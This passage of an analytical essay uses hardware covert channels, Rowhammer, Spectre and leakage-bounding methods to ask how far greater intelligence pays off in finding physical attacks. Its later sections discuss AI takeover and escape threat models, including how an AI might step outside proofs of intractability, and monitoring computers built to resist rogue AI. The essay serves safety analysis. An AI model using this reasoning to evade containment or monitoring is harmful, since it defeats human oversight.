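Böhme and Falk assume that the fuzzer stays the same. A better one changes the probabilities, and Murali and colleagues reproduce a comparison that measures the improvement. Sandsifter, an early tool, tested 937 million instruction encodings on a processor and found 3.96 million that the processor accepted but the manual did not list. SkipScan, which uses rules about the structure of instructions to avoid redundant tests, found the same number with 242 million tests, about a quarter as many. A third tool, UISFuzz, ran only 131 million tests but skipped too much and missed nearly half of the unlisted encodings. If each new bug requires twice as many tests as the last, a saving the size of SkipScan's is enough to find about two more bugs with the same number of tests.

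Some knowledge is worth far more than that. A random sequence of instructions would practically never set up two virtual machines and switch between them correctly, but Oleksenko and colleagues' templates make every test do so. Earlier versions of the same tool worked only inside the operating system, so no number of extra computers would have let them find the leak between virtual machines on Zen 4. Likewise, a tool whose detector cannot recognise a leak will never report it, however many tests it runs.

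Böhme and Falk's measurements may not carry over to hardware. They counted crashes and newly reached code in programs that anyone can copy onto any machine, whereas a search for flaws in Zen 4 processors requires those processors, and two memory modules of the same model can have different weak cells. Hardware tests are also noisy, so tools have to repeat them, and commercial chips give little feedback on what a test reached. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on processors, with the same fuzzer running on one machine, then ten, then a hundred. The argument about rarity should hold wherever tests are random and some flaws appear much more easily than others, but how quickly costs rise on hardware is unknown.

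Most of the effort so far has also been human. Oleksenko and colleagues found four new leaks in 88 machine-days, or 22 per leak, which is little next to the work of building the tool and investigating its reports. Four of the seven microarchitectural fuzzers in Murali and colleagues' survey need manual analysis of their output. If language models take over that analysis, as ProcReverser begins to do for experiments, machine time may become the larger part of the effort, and Böhme and Falk's result would then matter more.

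### Sparse or dense

In 2014 the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that the benefit of fixing a vulnerability depends on how many remain. If vulnerabilities are sparse, finding and fixing one noticeably reduces the number left for attackers, but if they are dense, doing so makes almost no difference because an attacker can easily find another.

The density of flaws can be estimated from how often independent searchers find the same ones. If two people each catch, mark and release 100 fish from a pond, and 50 of the fish are the same, the pond probably holds about 200. If only one is the same, it holds about 10,000. Estimates for software vary. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 secret vulnerabilities and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7 per cent of such a stockpile each year. The same year, Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher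 Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in products such as web browsers and Android, and found that at least two parties had independently discovered 15 to 20 per cent of them within a year. The lower figure comes from flaws that skilled people had kept for their own use, which were probably harder to find than average. Either figure suggests that many flaws remain, though the overlap would also be low if searchers looked in different places.

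Only partial comparisons of this kind are possible for hardware. BETA found four of the channels that Osiris had reported and eight that nobody had reported, so the pool of timing channels was larger than Osiris's list. But the two tools ran on different sets of processors, and BETA's designers knew Osiris's results, so the overlap is too unreliable to estimate a total. Different groups reported Spectre at nearly the same time, but they had relied on much of the same literature, so the timing is only weak evidence that the pool is small.

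The answer probably also depends on what one counts. Working hammering patterns are common, since a 12-hour search found one for every module that Jattke and colleagues tried. The instruction sequences that μRL produced are common too, as each of its eight classes appeared in many variations. Physical mechanisms seem much rarer, judging by the years that passed between the reports of Rowhammer, RowPress and ColumnDisturb. Blocking one pattern leaves the others working, as the makers of DDR4 memory discovered, while removing a mechanism disables every pattern that relied on it.

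## Listing physical leaks versus bounding them

Designers who cannot find every leak may still be able to limit how much information escapes. In Yudkowsky's sense, a domain is not rich if its known rules let us exclude outcomes. If engineers could prove that at most one bit a year leaves a computer by any route, the computer would be a narrow domain in that respect, however many routes it had. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have tried both to list leaks and to limit them.

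### Lampson's list

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. He listed the ways it might do so. The program could remember the data until its owner next called it, write it to a file or send it in a message. It could also encode data in the bill for its services, because the owner gets a copy. A standard bill format would reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits.

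The last two examples are less obvious. Some systems stop programs from reading a file while another is writing to it, so a program can signal a 1 or a 0 by opening or closing a file that it never changes. A program can also vary how much it computes, and a second program can read the message from how slowly the system runs. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code will get information through such a noisy channel as long as the effect is not zero.

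He thought the designers of an operating system would have to enumerate every channel and block each one. The number of channels was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", but he doubted that any rigorous method would identify all of them in a system of even moderate complexity. His examples covered every kind of channel he had been able to think of.

Every receiver on Lampson's list is a program or person using the same computer, so the list leaves out anyone outside with an aerial. His strictest rule, that a confined program should call no other program, would not stop the program from drawing current and emitting radio waves.

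He also suggested masking, in which the customer decides in advance what each channel will show, such as how long the program appears to run. The operating system enforces this by slowing the program down or making unnecessary disk reads. Accepting some leakage and limiting the channel's capacity takes less overhead. Both remedies require somebody to have noticed the channel first.

### A matrix of shared resources

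Richard Kemmerer made the listing more systematic in 1983 with the shared resource matrix. It relies on the fact that a sender and a receiver inside a computer need something in common. According to *Estimating Covert Channel Bandwidth in Operating Systems*, Kemmerer's minimum conditions for one class of channel include a variable that both programs can access and some way for the sender to alter it. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, a manual for the US National Computer Security Center, describes the procedure:

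1. Examine every operation that a program can request from the operating system.
2. Draw a table with the operations as rows and the attributes of shared resources as columns. Mark a cell R if the operation reads the attribute and M if it modifies it.
3. Add indirect reads. If an operation reads $x$, and another operation sets $x$ according to $y$, the first operation can reveal $y$.
4. Find the columns that contain both an R and an M, and ask whether a program handling secrets could do the modifying while a less trusted program did the reading. Discard the harmless cases, such as programs that may communicate anyway.
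5. Work out how two programs would actually use each channel that remains.

One of Gligor's examples comes from UNIX, which doesn't let programs remove a directory that still contains files. A program handling secrets can put a file in a suitable directory or leave it empty. A less trusted program then tries to remove the directory and receives one bit, depending on whether it gets an error. In the matrix, the column for "is the directory empty?" has an M in the row for creating a file and an R in the row for removing a directory. The designers could close this channel by allowing programs to remove non-empty directories, as the older Multics system did, but existing UNIX software may depend on this restriction.

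The method works on informal descriptions, but its results depend on how complete the description is. For three internal variables of Secure Xenix, a version of UNIX, Gligor compared a matrix drawn from the reference manuals with an automated analysis of the source code. The manuals omitted about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. Analysing the whole system's source code by hand took two programmer-years.

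Tools that trace information flow through a formal specification raise many false alarms. On Honeywell's SCOMP system, one tool flagged 68 flows that it could not prove safe, but only 14 of them caused covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a program of about twenty lines, and all but one were false.

A matrix for an operating system would normally have no column for a branch predictor's contents or the charge in a neighbouring row of memory. In 1993, Gligor wrote that people had done little practical work on applying these methods to hardware. He also thought some channels would exist however the operating system was specified, because programs share processors, buses and memory. Giving each processor its own cache would not remove these channels, since two programs could fill their caches and still compete for the bus.

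### How fast is too fast?

The US Department of Defense therefore set limits on channel speed. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of its evaluation criteria for secure computers (the "Orange Book"), treats more than 100 bits per second as high, because many terminals of the time ran at about that rate. It considers channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. It also recommends that, where possible, a system be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

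These thresholds make more sense for documents than for cryptographic keys. A 256-bit key leaks in just over four minutes at one bit per second, and in about 43 minutes at one bit every ten seconds.

The limits also depend on accurate estimates of a channel's maximum speed. Gligor recommends calculating it as if only the sender and receiver were using the machine, because other programs can slow a channel by up to about 75 per cent. This calculation does not allow for better attacks. The 2021 leak from Cloudflare Workers ran at one bit every 30 seconds, below even the threshold for keeping records. The improved attack of 2026 ran at well above one bit per second.

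US government guidance still includes both steps. CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces the current federal control, under which organisations identify potential covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. But none of the standard baselines includes this control, not even the one for high-impact systems.

### Proving that one program cannot affect another

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a definition of security that needs no list of channels. Let $w$ be a sequence of requests to the operating system that ends with a request from program $Y$, and let $Y(w)$ be the reply that $Y$ receives. Let $w/X$ be the same sequence without any of program $X$'s requests. Then $X$ does not interfere with $Y$ if, for every such sequence,

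$$Y(w) = Y(w/X).$$

Any channel from $X$ to $Y$ that works through the replies would make the two sides differ for some $w$, so a proof of this condition rules out every such channel, including those nobody has thought of. The UNIX directory fails this condition because the error message depends on what the other program did.

But the proof covers only what the specification counts as a reply. If the specification leaves out how long a reply takes, a system can satisfy the condition and still leak through timing. In 2013 the developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, published a proof that it controls the flow of information between programs, but the proof does not cover timing channels.

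### Cryptography that allows for leaks

Standard proofs in cryptography assume that an attacker sees only messages and public keys. Micali and Reyzin objected in *Physically Observable Cryptography* (2004) that such proofs cannot protect against attacks that measure power consumption or electromagnetic fields. Their alternative let the attacker measure the device but assumed that only computation leaks information, so it treated stored data as safe until the device used it.

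In 2008 J. Alex Halderman and colleagues, mostly at Princeton, disproved this assumption with cold-boot attacks. Ordinary memory chips keep most of their data for seconds after they lose power, and for much longer when cold. The researchers cooled the chips with upside-down cans of compressed air, cut the power, and read the contents with another machine or operating system. They recovered the keys to several popular disk-encryption programs, even when the keys were not in use.

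Engineers had known since the 1970s that memory chips retain data without power and that cooling prolongs this, so only the use of the effect was unforeseen. Another, less dramatic problem with the assumption was that the leakage current of idle transistors can depend on the data they hold.

Cryptographers responded by limiting how much leaks instead of which parts leak. Kalai and Chen (2011), in *Cryptography Against Continual Memory Leakage*, contrast Micali and Reyzin's model with the memory-leakage model, in which everything in memory can leak. For public-key encryption, the definition takes the form of a game:

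1. The system generates a public key $pk$ and a secret key $sk$, and the attacker receives $pk$.
2. The attacker chooses functions $f_1, \dots, f_q$, one at a time, and receives $f_1(sk), \dots, f_q(sk)$. Any function that a computer can evaluate in reasonable time is allowed, but the answers may total at most $\ell$ bits.
3. The attacker then chooses two messages of equal length, $m_0$ and $m_1$. The system picks $b$ as 0 or 1 at random and gives the attacker an encryption of $m_b$.
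4. The attacker makes a guess, $b'$, at which message it was.

The scheme is secure against $\ell$ bits of leakage if, for every attacker with realistic computing power,

$$\Pr[b' = b] \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon(n),$$

where $n$ sets the size of the keys and $\varepsilon(n)$ becomes negligible as $n$ grows. In other words, the attacker can do almost no better than toss a coin. The functions stand for physical measurements, and it does not matter whether the attacker made them with an aerial, a thermometer or some instrument that nobody has invented. The leakage has to stop before step 3, because otherwise the attacker could choose a function that decrypts the message and leaks the answer, which is only one bit.

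If a key has 1,000 random bits and 200 of them leak, the attacker's chance of guessing the whole key is still at most $2^{-800}$. But a scheme can fail long before the attacker knows the whole key. In 2009 Nadia Heninger and Hovav Shacham showed that an attacker can reconstruct a typical stored RSA private key from a random 27 per cent of its bits. Leakage-resilient schemes therefore need a different design.

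A fixed limit on total leakage is a problem for a device that runs for years. *Cryptography Against Continuous Memory Attacks* explains that schemes with such a limit offer no way to refresh the secret key. Continuous models limit the leakage in each period and change the secret key between periods, but many of them had to restrict the type of leakage again, often by assuming that only computation leaks. *Overcoming the Hole in the Bucket* presents schemes that do not need this assumption and remain secure if an attacker learns a constant fraction of the secret memory in every period.

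Another approach is to make the key very large. If malware can send out at most 10 gigabytes before somebody notices, a suitable scheme with a larger key can stay secure. A covert channel at 1,000 bits per second would need about two and a half years to send 10 gigabytes, but at TrojPix's peak rate it would take less than three hours.

The mathematics does not provide a value for $\ell$. One recording of a chip's power consumption can be megabytes long, far longer than the key. An engineer has to argue that it contains only a little information about the key, which is a claim about the hardware. An attacker who measures more often or more precisely than the engineer expected can exceed the limit.

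### Constant-time code

Programmers who write encryption software can limit leaks more practically by making a program's timing independent of its secrets. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) gives the usual rules from before Spectre. A program must not branch on a secret, use a secret to choose a memory address, or pass a secret to an instruction whose duration depends on its inputs.

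The guarantee depends on the processor leaking nothing else, and that assumption has failed several times. Spectre leaked secrets that the program itself never used. Hertzbleed, in 2022, exploited the way processors slow down near their power limit. The power they draw depends on the data they process, so constant-time code can take different amounts of real time for different keys. In 2024, GoFetch exploited a feature of Apple processors that looks for data resembling memory addresses and fetches whatever is stored there, even if the program never uses the data as an address.

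Intel and ARM now offer modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process. According to Reineke, these guarantees do not rule out timing variation caused by speculative execution.

### Leakage contracts

Because instruction sets do not specify timing, programmers who write constant-time code have to guess what a processor leaks. The 2021 paper *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* proposed a framework for specifying this in a leakage contract, which describes what an attacker might learn from each instruction.

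Reineke illustrates this with a simple processor whose divisions take 32 cycles, except that dividing by 0 or 1 takes one cycle. A contract that lists the divisor as leaking is sound for this processor, although it is stricter than necessary, because an attacker can learn only whether the divisor is one of those two values. A contract that lists only the number being divided is unsound, because dividing 0 by 0 and dividing 0 by 42 look the same under that contract but take different times.

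The guarantee has two parts. Let $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ be two starting states of the machine that differ only in secret data, written $\sigma \equiv_\pi \sigma'$, where $\pi$ is the policy that defines what is secret. Let $LC$ be the record that the contract produces when the program runs, and $ATK$ what the attacker can observe. If the processor's caches and predictors start in the same condition both times, then

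$$\sigma \equiv_\pi \sigma' \;\Rightarrow\; LC(\sigma) = LC(\sigma') \;\Rightarrow\; ATK(\sigma) = ATK(\sigma').$$

The programmer has to prove the first implication and the chip designer the second. Oleksenko and colleagues tested commercial processors for violations of the second, but testing cannot prove that there are none.

Researchers have proved the second implication for small open-source processors. Reineke writes that existing methods do not scale to complex commercial ones, whose designs are also secret. The attacker's view, $ATK$, is also an assumption. A common choice lets the attacker see when each instruction finishes, but not power use or radio emissions. One group has proved a separate contract for power leakage on the small Ibex processor.

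Moreno Sánchez, Patrignani and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Template-free Synthesis of Instruction-Centric Leakage Contracts for Black-Box CPUs*, tried to learn contracts for processors whose designs they could not see. Their tool, MALCOS, starts with an empty contract and tests the processor for a leak the contract does not cover. When it finds one, it adds a clause that accounts for the leak while separating as few harmless cases as possible. It then continues testing, and finally removes unneeded clauses.

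The team first tested the tool on five artificial targets whose leaks they had defined themselves. The x86 version ran 10,000 random programs for each target, and its contracts captured every leak in the validation tests. Four of the five contracts were also fully precise, meaning they listed nothing that the attacker could not observe. In the fifth, 79 per cent of the differences that the contract exposed were real leaks, up from 14 per cent before unnecessary clauses were removed.

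On two real processors, one x86 and one ARM, MALCOS learned clauses for well-known leaks, such as those through the data cache. The researchers call the contracts "boundedly sound" because they capture all the leaks that appeared in testing. Such a contract is therefore a list of observed leaks, and programmers could not have learned from it about a leak that the tests failed to trigger.

### Time protection

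An operating system can also try to stop programs from affecting each other's timing. In 2019 Qian Ge, Gernot Heiser and colleagues called this time protection, by analogy with existing memory protection, and built a version of it into seL4. It gives each security domain its own part of the shared cache. Before switching to another domain, it clears the smaller components that it cannot divide, then waits until a fixed time has passed so that the length of the switch does not leak information.

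Time protection works without knowledge of any particular attack, but it assumes that the operating system can divide or clear every component whose state affects timing. The group found this assumption false on the Intel and ARM processors they examined, where some state survived every clearing operation the hardware offered. Later researchers added an instruction that clears such state to an open-source processor. Time protection also does not cover the case Gligor described, in which programs running at the same time on separate processor cores compete for the same bus.

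### Counting, shielding and distance

Per-row activation counting, the current proposal against Rowhammer, is also a bound. It assumes that no cell flips below a set number of activations, but RowPress makes that hard to guarantee. The counters also create a new leak, because the chip pauses to refresh threatened rows. Researchers showed in 2025 that an attacker can time these pauses to learn about what other programs are doing.

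For radio signals, physics provides a more general limit. Shannon's formula implies that even with unlimited bandwidth, a channel with signal power $S$ cannot carry more than

$$C_{\max} = \frac{S}{kT\ln 2}$$

bits per second, where $T$ is the temperature that describes the receiver's noise and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, about $1.4\times10^{-23}$ joules per degree. At room temperature, each bit needs at least $2.8\times10^{-21}$ joules. If only $10^{-18}$ watts of radio power escapes through a shield, no code, aerial or choice of frequency can deliver more than about 360 bits per second to a receiver with room-temperature noise.

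Nobody has broken this law, but operators have been wrong about how much power escapes. ODINI's magnetic signals, for example, got out of a Faraday cage. The military's TEMPEST rules also rely on distance, but distance limits based on known attacks are even less reliable. In 2014 the best video-cable channel reached 7 metres, and by 2026 TrojPix reached 208 metres.

No shield can contain a computer's heat, because nearly all the power the machine draws eventually has to leave the room. An operator can at best keep the total heat output constant, for example by running pointless work when the machine is idle. This applies Lampson's masking to heat, a channel he did not list.

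### Proofs that include the physics

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, wants to extend formal proof to hardware. He and the physicist Max Tegmark argued in 2023 that mathematical proofs could provide guarantees that hold even against a highly intelligent AI, because no amount of intelligence can violate the laws of physics. Omohundro concedes that chip companies have mostly verified digital circuits and neglected other physical routes of attack. He thinks a full solution to Rowhammer will probably need a formal model of the memory chip's electromagnetic and material physics. Engineers might use such a model to identify every dangerous access pattern, then automatically translate software into equivalent programs that never produce one.

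The main objection is that a proof holds only for the model it assumes. Suppose engineers had tried Omohundro's plan in 2014. Kim and colleagues attributed bit flips to activations alone that year, so a reasonable model would have counted only those. The engineers could have correctly proved that their translated programs never exceeded the safe number of activations, but RowPress, which needs far fewer, would still have flipped bits.

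A model based on deeper physics might have predicted RowPress, but it would need details that manufacturers keep secret or do not know. A chip's weakest cells often result from tiny manufacturing variations that differ between chips and do not appear in the design. An engineer could assume a worst case for every cell, but would then have to decide how bad the worst case is.

Omohundro's approach would still improve on current practice. A proof requires engineers to write down their assumptions, which others can then test directly. With DDR4 memory, by contrast, outsiders had to work out the secret defences before they could check the manufacturers' claims.

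## From these cases to returns to intelligence

Physical devices have uses that their designers did not foresee, but greater intelligence keeps bringing benefits only if more intelligent searchers find more of these uses and the uses they find are valuable.

### What produced the discoveries

The discoveries drew on trials, physical access to the device, specialist knowledge and reasoning, in very different proportions.

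| Discovery | Trials | Physical access | Specialist knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's tone discriminator | 250,000, automatic | One chip wired to a tone generator | Enough electronics to design the score | None in the search itself |
| Rowhammer, 2014 | A survey of 129 memory modules | Equipment that controlled a chip's timing | Similar errors in flash memory | Suspecting that ordinary memory had them too |
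| Spectre, 2017 | Probably few | An ordinary PC | Cache timing and branch prediction | Combining facts that others had published |
| Radio reception without a radio, 2025 | More than 450,000 combinations | Bare circuit boards and a transmitter | Radio interference | Expecting the effect and planning the search |

To separate these contributions, an experimenter would change one and keep the others constant. The attacks on Nvidia's A6000 graphics card happen to come fairly close to this. In 2026 GPUThor produced at least 500 times as many bit flips as earlier attacks on a group of cards that included the A6000. Any laboratory could buy the card, so the improvement came mostly from a better idea of how to hammer its memory. But the later team could read the earlier teams' papers, so a newcomer of ordinary ability in 2026 might have outdone a brilliant one in 2025.

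Thompson's experiment isolates the contribution of reasoning a little better. His search was stuck on circuits that merely copied their input until he changed a constant in the scoring function by less than one per cent. More tests with the old score would probably not have helped, so a little understanding, applied in the right place, was more useful than many extra trials.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests how to judge whether intelligence limits progress in a field. He asks whether the same few researchers keep making the discoveries, which would point to skill rather than random search. He also asks whether somebody could have made them years earlier, and whether they came from small projects that nobody thought promising or from heavily funded ones. For the major tools of biology, he thinks the answers point to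 intelligence as a limit. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He estimates that such discoveries would come at least ten times faster with many more talented, creative researchers.

Spectre resembles CRISPR in that the facts behind it were in print for more than a decade before anyone combined them. By contrast, a cleverer researcher could have found Rowhammer only a couple of years sooner, because the oldest vulnerable module in the 2014 survey dated from 2010 and Intel's engineers had described the problem by 2012.

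Amodei's questions have weaknesses as a test. A laboratory that has built special equipment has a head start on the next discovery, regardless of how able its members are. And once we know which facts to combine, it is easy to say that somebody could have made a discovery earlier.

### Blind search as a floor

Thompson's program had no knowledge of transistors or tones, yet it found an effect that specialists could not fully explain. Its success therefore looks like evidence for returns to experiment.

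People who expect high returns to intelligence can reply that a reasoner should be able to find at least what blind search can find, because the reasoner can also run the search. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight.

Let $F(n)$ be the number of useful behaviours that a blind search can expect to find in $n$ tests. A reasoner with the same equipment can spend half of its tests on blind search and half on its own ideas, and so can expect at least

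$$F(n/2).$$

If each class of behaviour is ten times rarer than the last, as in the earlier illustration of bug-hunting, giving blind search only half the tests reduces its reach by only about $\log_{10} 2 \approx 0.3$ of a class. The reasoner can use the other half to test its own ideas, and anything they turn up that the blind half missed is a gain.

The reply is sound, but it gives little indication of how far above the floor a reasoner would get. It holds whether the reasoner finds 5 per cent more than blind search or a hundred times more. It also assumes the reasoner is willing to try things that look pointless. Few engineers would have spent half their time loading random bits into Thompson's chip, because they had good reasons to think circuits with uncontrolled loops were useless.

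Yudkowsky compares designers by how intelligent they are and how many possibilities they try. On one estimate he cites, natural selection tried between $10^{30}$ and $10^{40}$ organisms before it produced people. Human engineers try very few designs, but they often beat evolution at particular tasks, as a wheeled vehicle outruns a cheetah. He worries about an AI between evolution and human engineers, less capable than a human computer scientist but able to try far more changes. On the same estimate, evolution's search was at least $4\times10^{24}$ times larger than Thompson's run of 250,000 tests, which helps to explain why that run produced nothing more elaborate than a hundred-cell circuit.

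Today's hardware fuzzers are in this middle ground. They use more information about their target than Thompson's algorithm did, and they run more tests than a person could. They have found real leaks, but people still designed the detectors and chose where to look, so we cannot yet infer from their results what an independent machine searcher of that kind would achieve.

### Can reasoning replace experiments?

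Amodei borrows the economic idea of the *marginal return* to an input, which is how much more one gets by adding a little more of it. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so more pilots do not help if it has run out of planes. He proposes asking, in the same way, what else intelligence needs to be useful.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the answer. Let $E$ be the amount of experiment, $R$ the amount of reasoning and $D$ the resulting discoveries, all in arbitrary units. If reasoning can fully replace experiments, we might write $D = (E+R)/2$. If each needs the other, a common choice is

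$$D = \frac{2ER}{E+R}.$$

With the amount of experiment fixed at 1, more reasoning has the following effect:

| Reasoning | Discoveries if reasoning replaces experiments | Discoveries if each needs the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 2.0 |

If each needs the other, no amount of reasoning can more than double the original output. Some economists use a similar formula for the whole economy, with physical capability and intelligence as the inputs, and conclude that the returns to intelligence level off however fast AI improves.

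A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal argues that experiments are hard to replace because knowing the laws of physics is very different from being able to calculate with them. A single equation governs the electrons in a crystal, but storing an exact solution for the 28 electrons in one unit of table salt, with space divided into only ten points in each direction, would take about $10^{84}$ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

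Physicists therefore use approximations. In titotal's illustration, a rough method that takes a minute for 100 electrons takes two years for 10,000, and a more accurate one would take 19,000 years. Even the more accurate method was 11 per cent out on a basic electrical property of zinc oxide. A perfect calculation would still require data on which impurities a particular sample contains, and the weak cells in a memory module pose the same problem.

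titotal concludes that an AI with ambitious physical plans would have to run experiments, and these take time, go wrong and may reveal what it is doing. One reply on the forum LessWrong used timing attacks as a counterexample, since they had broken encryption methods that cryptographers had proved secure. In the same way, a proof that a plan is intractable under one set of assumptions only means that an AI must find a way to step outside them. titotal answered that one could say this about any plan at all. If a critic showed that an AI could not kill everybody with a burst of gamma rays, its defenders could always say that it would think of something else.

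The timing-leak example supports titotal more than the reply suggests. The proofs did have a gap, but researchers confirmed and exploited it by measuring real machines. The example shows that a clever attacker may know what to measure, which is a reason to expect reasoning and experiment to work together.

Experiments on computers are also unusually quick. Amodei lists the speed of the outside world as a limit on intelligence, and biologists often wait days or weeks for cells to grow. A Rowhammer test needs only one 64-millisecond refresh window, which allows about 1.35 million tests a day on one bank of memory, compared with 17,280 a day for Thompson's five-second tests. Many processor and memory attacks need no instrument except the computer itself, so a program that can run code can also run the experiments. If high returns to intelligence exist anywhere in the physical world, computer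 hardware is a likely place to find them because experiments on it are quick and need little equipment, and for the same reason those returns might not carry over to chemistry or medicine.

Amodei's other limits are lack of data, chaotic or otherwise unpredictable systems, constraints that people impose, and the laws of physics. He expects intelligence to find ways round many of them over time, for instance by designing better instruments. But he expects "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence" to make AI self-improvement matter less than many people imagine. One critic on LessWrong doubted that anyone could be confident these bottlenecks are unavoidable.

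### What a hardware attack needs

In 2022 an engineer posting on LessWrong as anonymousaisafety objected to using Rowhammer in arguments about AI. The engineer wrote that nobody had seen a real attack after eight years of papers, because such attacks work only when a long list of conditions holds. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 let us check that list.

| Condition on the 2022 list | The attacks of 2025 and 2026 |
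|---|---|
| The attacker knows the exact hardware | Mostly still true. Phoenix needed different patterns for different modules, but an attacker can try both. |
| The attacker knows the operating system and other software | Still true, but many machines have the same software and settings. Phoenix took over a desktop with default settings. |
| The attacker knows what to change in memory, and where | True of Rowhammer. Spectre attacks change nothing. |
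| The target runs the attacker's code | True of all the attacks on memory and processors, and of the covert channels. |
| The attacker has minutes or days without interruption | Weaker. One complete Phoenix attack took 109 seconds. Interrupt Injection took 18 minutes and relied on interruptions. |
| The target does not quickly find and repair errors in memory, or the attacker knows its error-correcting code | Weaker. GPUThor defeated the error correction on Nvidia cards. Very frequent repair may still work. |
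| The target has no backup hardware, such as three computers that compare results | Probably still a good defence against bit flips. It would not stop Spectre, because each computer would hold the secret. |
| The target does not crash | Still a risk with Rowhammer. Spectre leaves the victim's results unchanged. |

The engineer applied the list to hardware vulnerabilities in general, but it fits Rowhammer much better than Spectre. The list's condition on time has weakened most.

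The attacker must still run code on the target, and the engineer's main argument depends on this requirement. "It isn't about the intelligence of the adversary," the engineer wrote, because the victim practically has to help. A designer who wants a secure machine can keep its program in read-only memory, leave out the browser, accept only authenticated messages in a fixed format, and limit how many arrive.

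Another commenter asked whether this would work for a machine with a complicated job, such as monitoring the internet for rogue AI, which requires reading messages that an attacker wrote. The engineer replied that it mattered which parts the attacker could control, not how complicated the job was. In the engineer's design, exposed computers inspect the traffic, and each can send only a short alert in a fixed format to a separate supervising computer. The engineer accepted that an attacker might take over the exposed computers. The commenter then pointed out that the detection software would need regular updates, which give an attacker another way in.

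For a satellite or a factory controller, the engineer's advice seems right, and a cleverer attacker would gain little from Rowhammer. Cloud companies cannot follow it because their business is running other people's programs, so anyone can meet the hardest condition on the list by renting a virtual machine.

This access has not yet made physical attacks common. None of the publicly reported intrusions by AI agents in 2026 appears to have relied on a physical effect.

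### When a discovery is worth having

A physical attack is useful only to the extent that it beats the alternatives. For one target, we can write the expected gain as

$$G = p_{\text{find}} \times p_{\text{hold}} \times (V - V_0).$$

Here $p_{\text{find}}$ is the chance of finding a working attack, $p_{\text{hold}}$ is the chance that its conditions then hold on the target, $V$ is the value of success, and $V_0$ is the value of the best ordinary route, such as a stolen password. If $V_0$ is larger than $V$, the attacker takes the ordinary route and the gain is zero.

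Suppose that an increase in intelligence triples the chance of finding an attack. The numbers below are invented and use a scale where complete success is worth 100.

| | Shared cloud server | Home computer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding an attack, before and after | 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.2 and 0.6 |
| Chance that the conditions hold | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Value of success | 100 | 100 |
| Value of the best ordinary route | 10 | 95 |
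| Gain before | 14.4 | 0.1 |
| Gain after | 43.2 | 0.3 |

The same improvement is worth 144 times as much on the server (28.8) as on the home computer (0.2). Attackers who want something from an ordinary user can usually send a convincing email instead. The groups that ESET found attacking isolated networks likewise carried data out on USB drives, so the radio channels would have added little.

The formula treats each target separately, but an attacker can use one discovery on many targets. With these numbers, an attack that worked equally well on 144 home computers would gain as much as an attack on one server. A discovery's value therefore depends on how well it transfers. Phoenix worked on every module its designers tested, whereas Thompson's circuit performed worse when he moved it to another corner of the same chip.

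More intelligence also improves the ordinary route, and this can reduce the gain from physics. Suppose that the more intelligent attacker can also get 80 out of the cloud server by exploiting ordinary software bugs, where the less intelligent one got 10. The gain from the physical attack is then

$$0.6 \times 0.8 \times (100 - 80) = 9.6,$$

which is less than the 14.4 it was worth before. If a failed physical attack leaves the ordinary route open, the attacker's expected total still rises from 24.4 to 89.6. In this example the returns to intelligence are high, but hardly any of them come from hidden physics.

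Recent events suggest that the ordinary route is improving quickly. *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* (Borah, 2026) reports that the AI model Anthropic announced in April 2026 had found thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, as well as a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. OODA Loop's *Mythos AI may be a cybersecurity threat* describes the model's finds as software vulnerabilities. These were programmers' mistakes, and finding them required no new physics.

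### Gains to defenders

Borah advises organisations to treat the model as "an audit you have already failed" as well as a warning of future attacks. A company that runs such a search on its own products can repair what it finds, so an increase in intelligence that raises an attacker's $p_{\text{find}}$ also helps the defender.

Because the formula multiplies its terms, a defender has to push only one of them close to zero. Keeping strangers' code off a machine does this for most hardware attacks, even if nobody knows which attacks exist. But an attacker can choose among many routes and targets, and needs only one combination in which every term is reasonably large.

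Chip manufacturers have the design files, which outsiders have to reconstruct by experiment. But a software company can send out a repair over the internet, while the memory modules that SK Hynix made up to the end of 2024 will stay vulnerable to Phoenix until their owners replace them or raise the refresh rate, which slows the memory. More intelligence on the defenders' side would therefore protect new hardware sooner than old, and attackers would have several years to use what they found.

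### Searches that nobody reports

These cases come from a record that leaves out most failures, so we cannot tell from it how often searches succeed. Suppose that researchers have published 20 successful searches for hardware flaws. The success rate would be 80 per cent if they had made 25 attempts, but only 2 per cent if they had made 1,000.

Some failures are published, such as Anders Fogh's early attempt at a Meltdown attack, but most of these appear in papers that also report a success. Oleksenko and colleagues gave an unusually complete account of their 304 campaigns, but they had aimed them at conditions that had produced leaks before, so a search of unfamiliar conditions would probably do worse.

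Secrecy has the opposite effect. Governments and criminals do not publish the flaws they use, and manufacturers have no reason to announce those they fix before a chip goes on sale. The public record therefore probably overstates how often a search succeeds and understates how many flaws exist. The success rate matters more for returns to intelligence, because it determines how much another unit of effort yields.

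Strange results are also more likely to be retold. Thompson's circuit and the evolved radio became famous because they are strange, while the many evolved circuits that work in ordinary ways are little known. People who know only the famous examples will think that searches through physical behaviour usually produce surprises.

### Helicopters and starships

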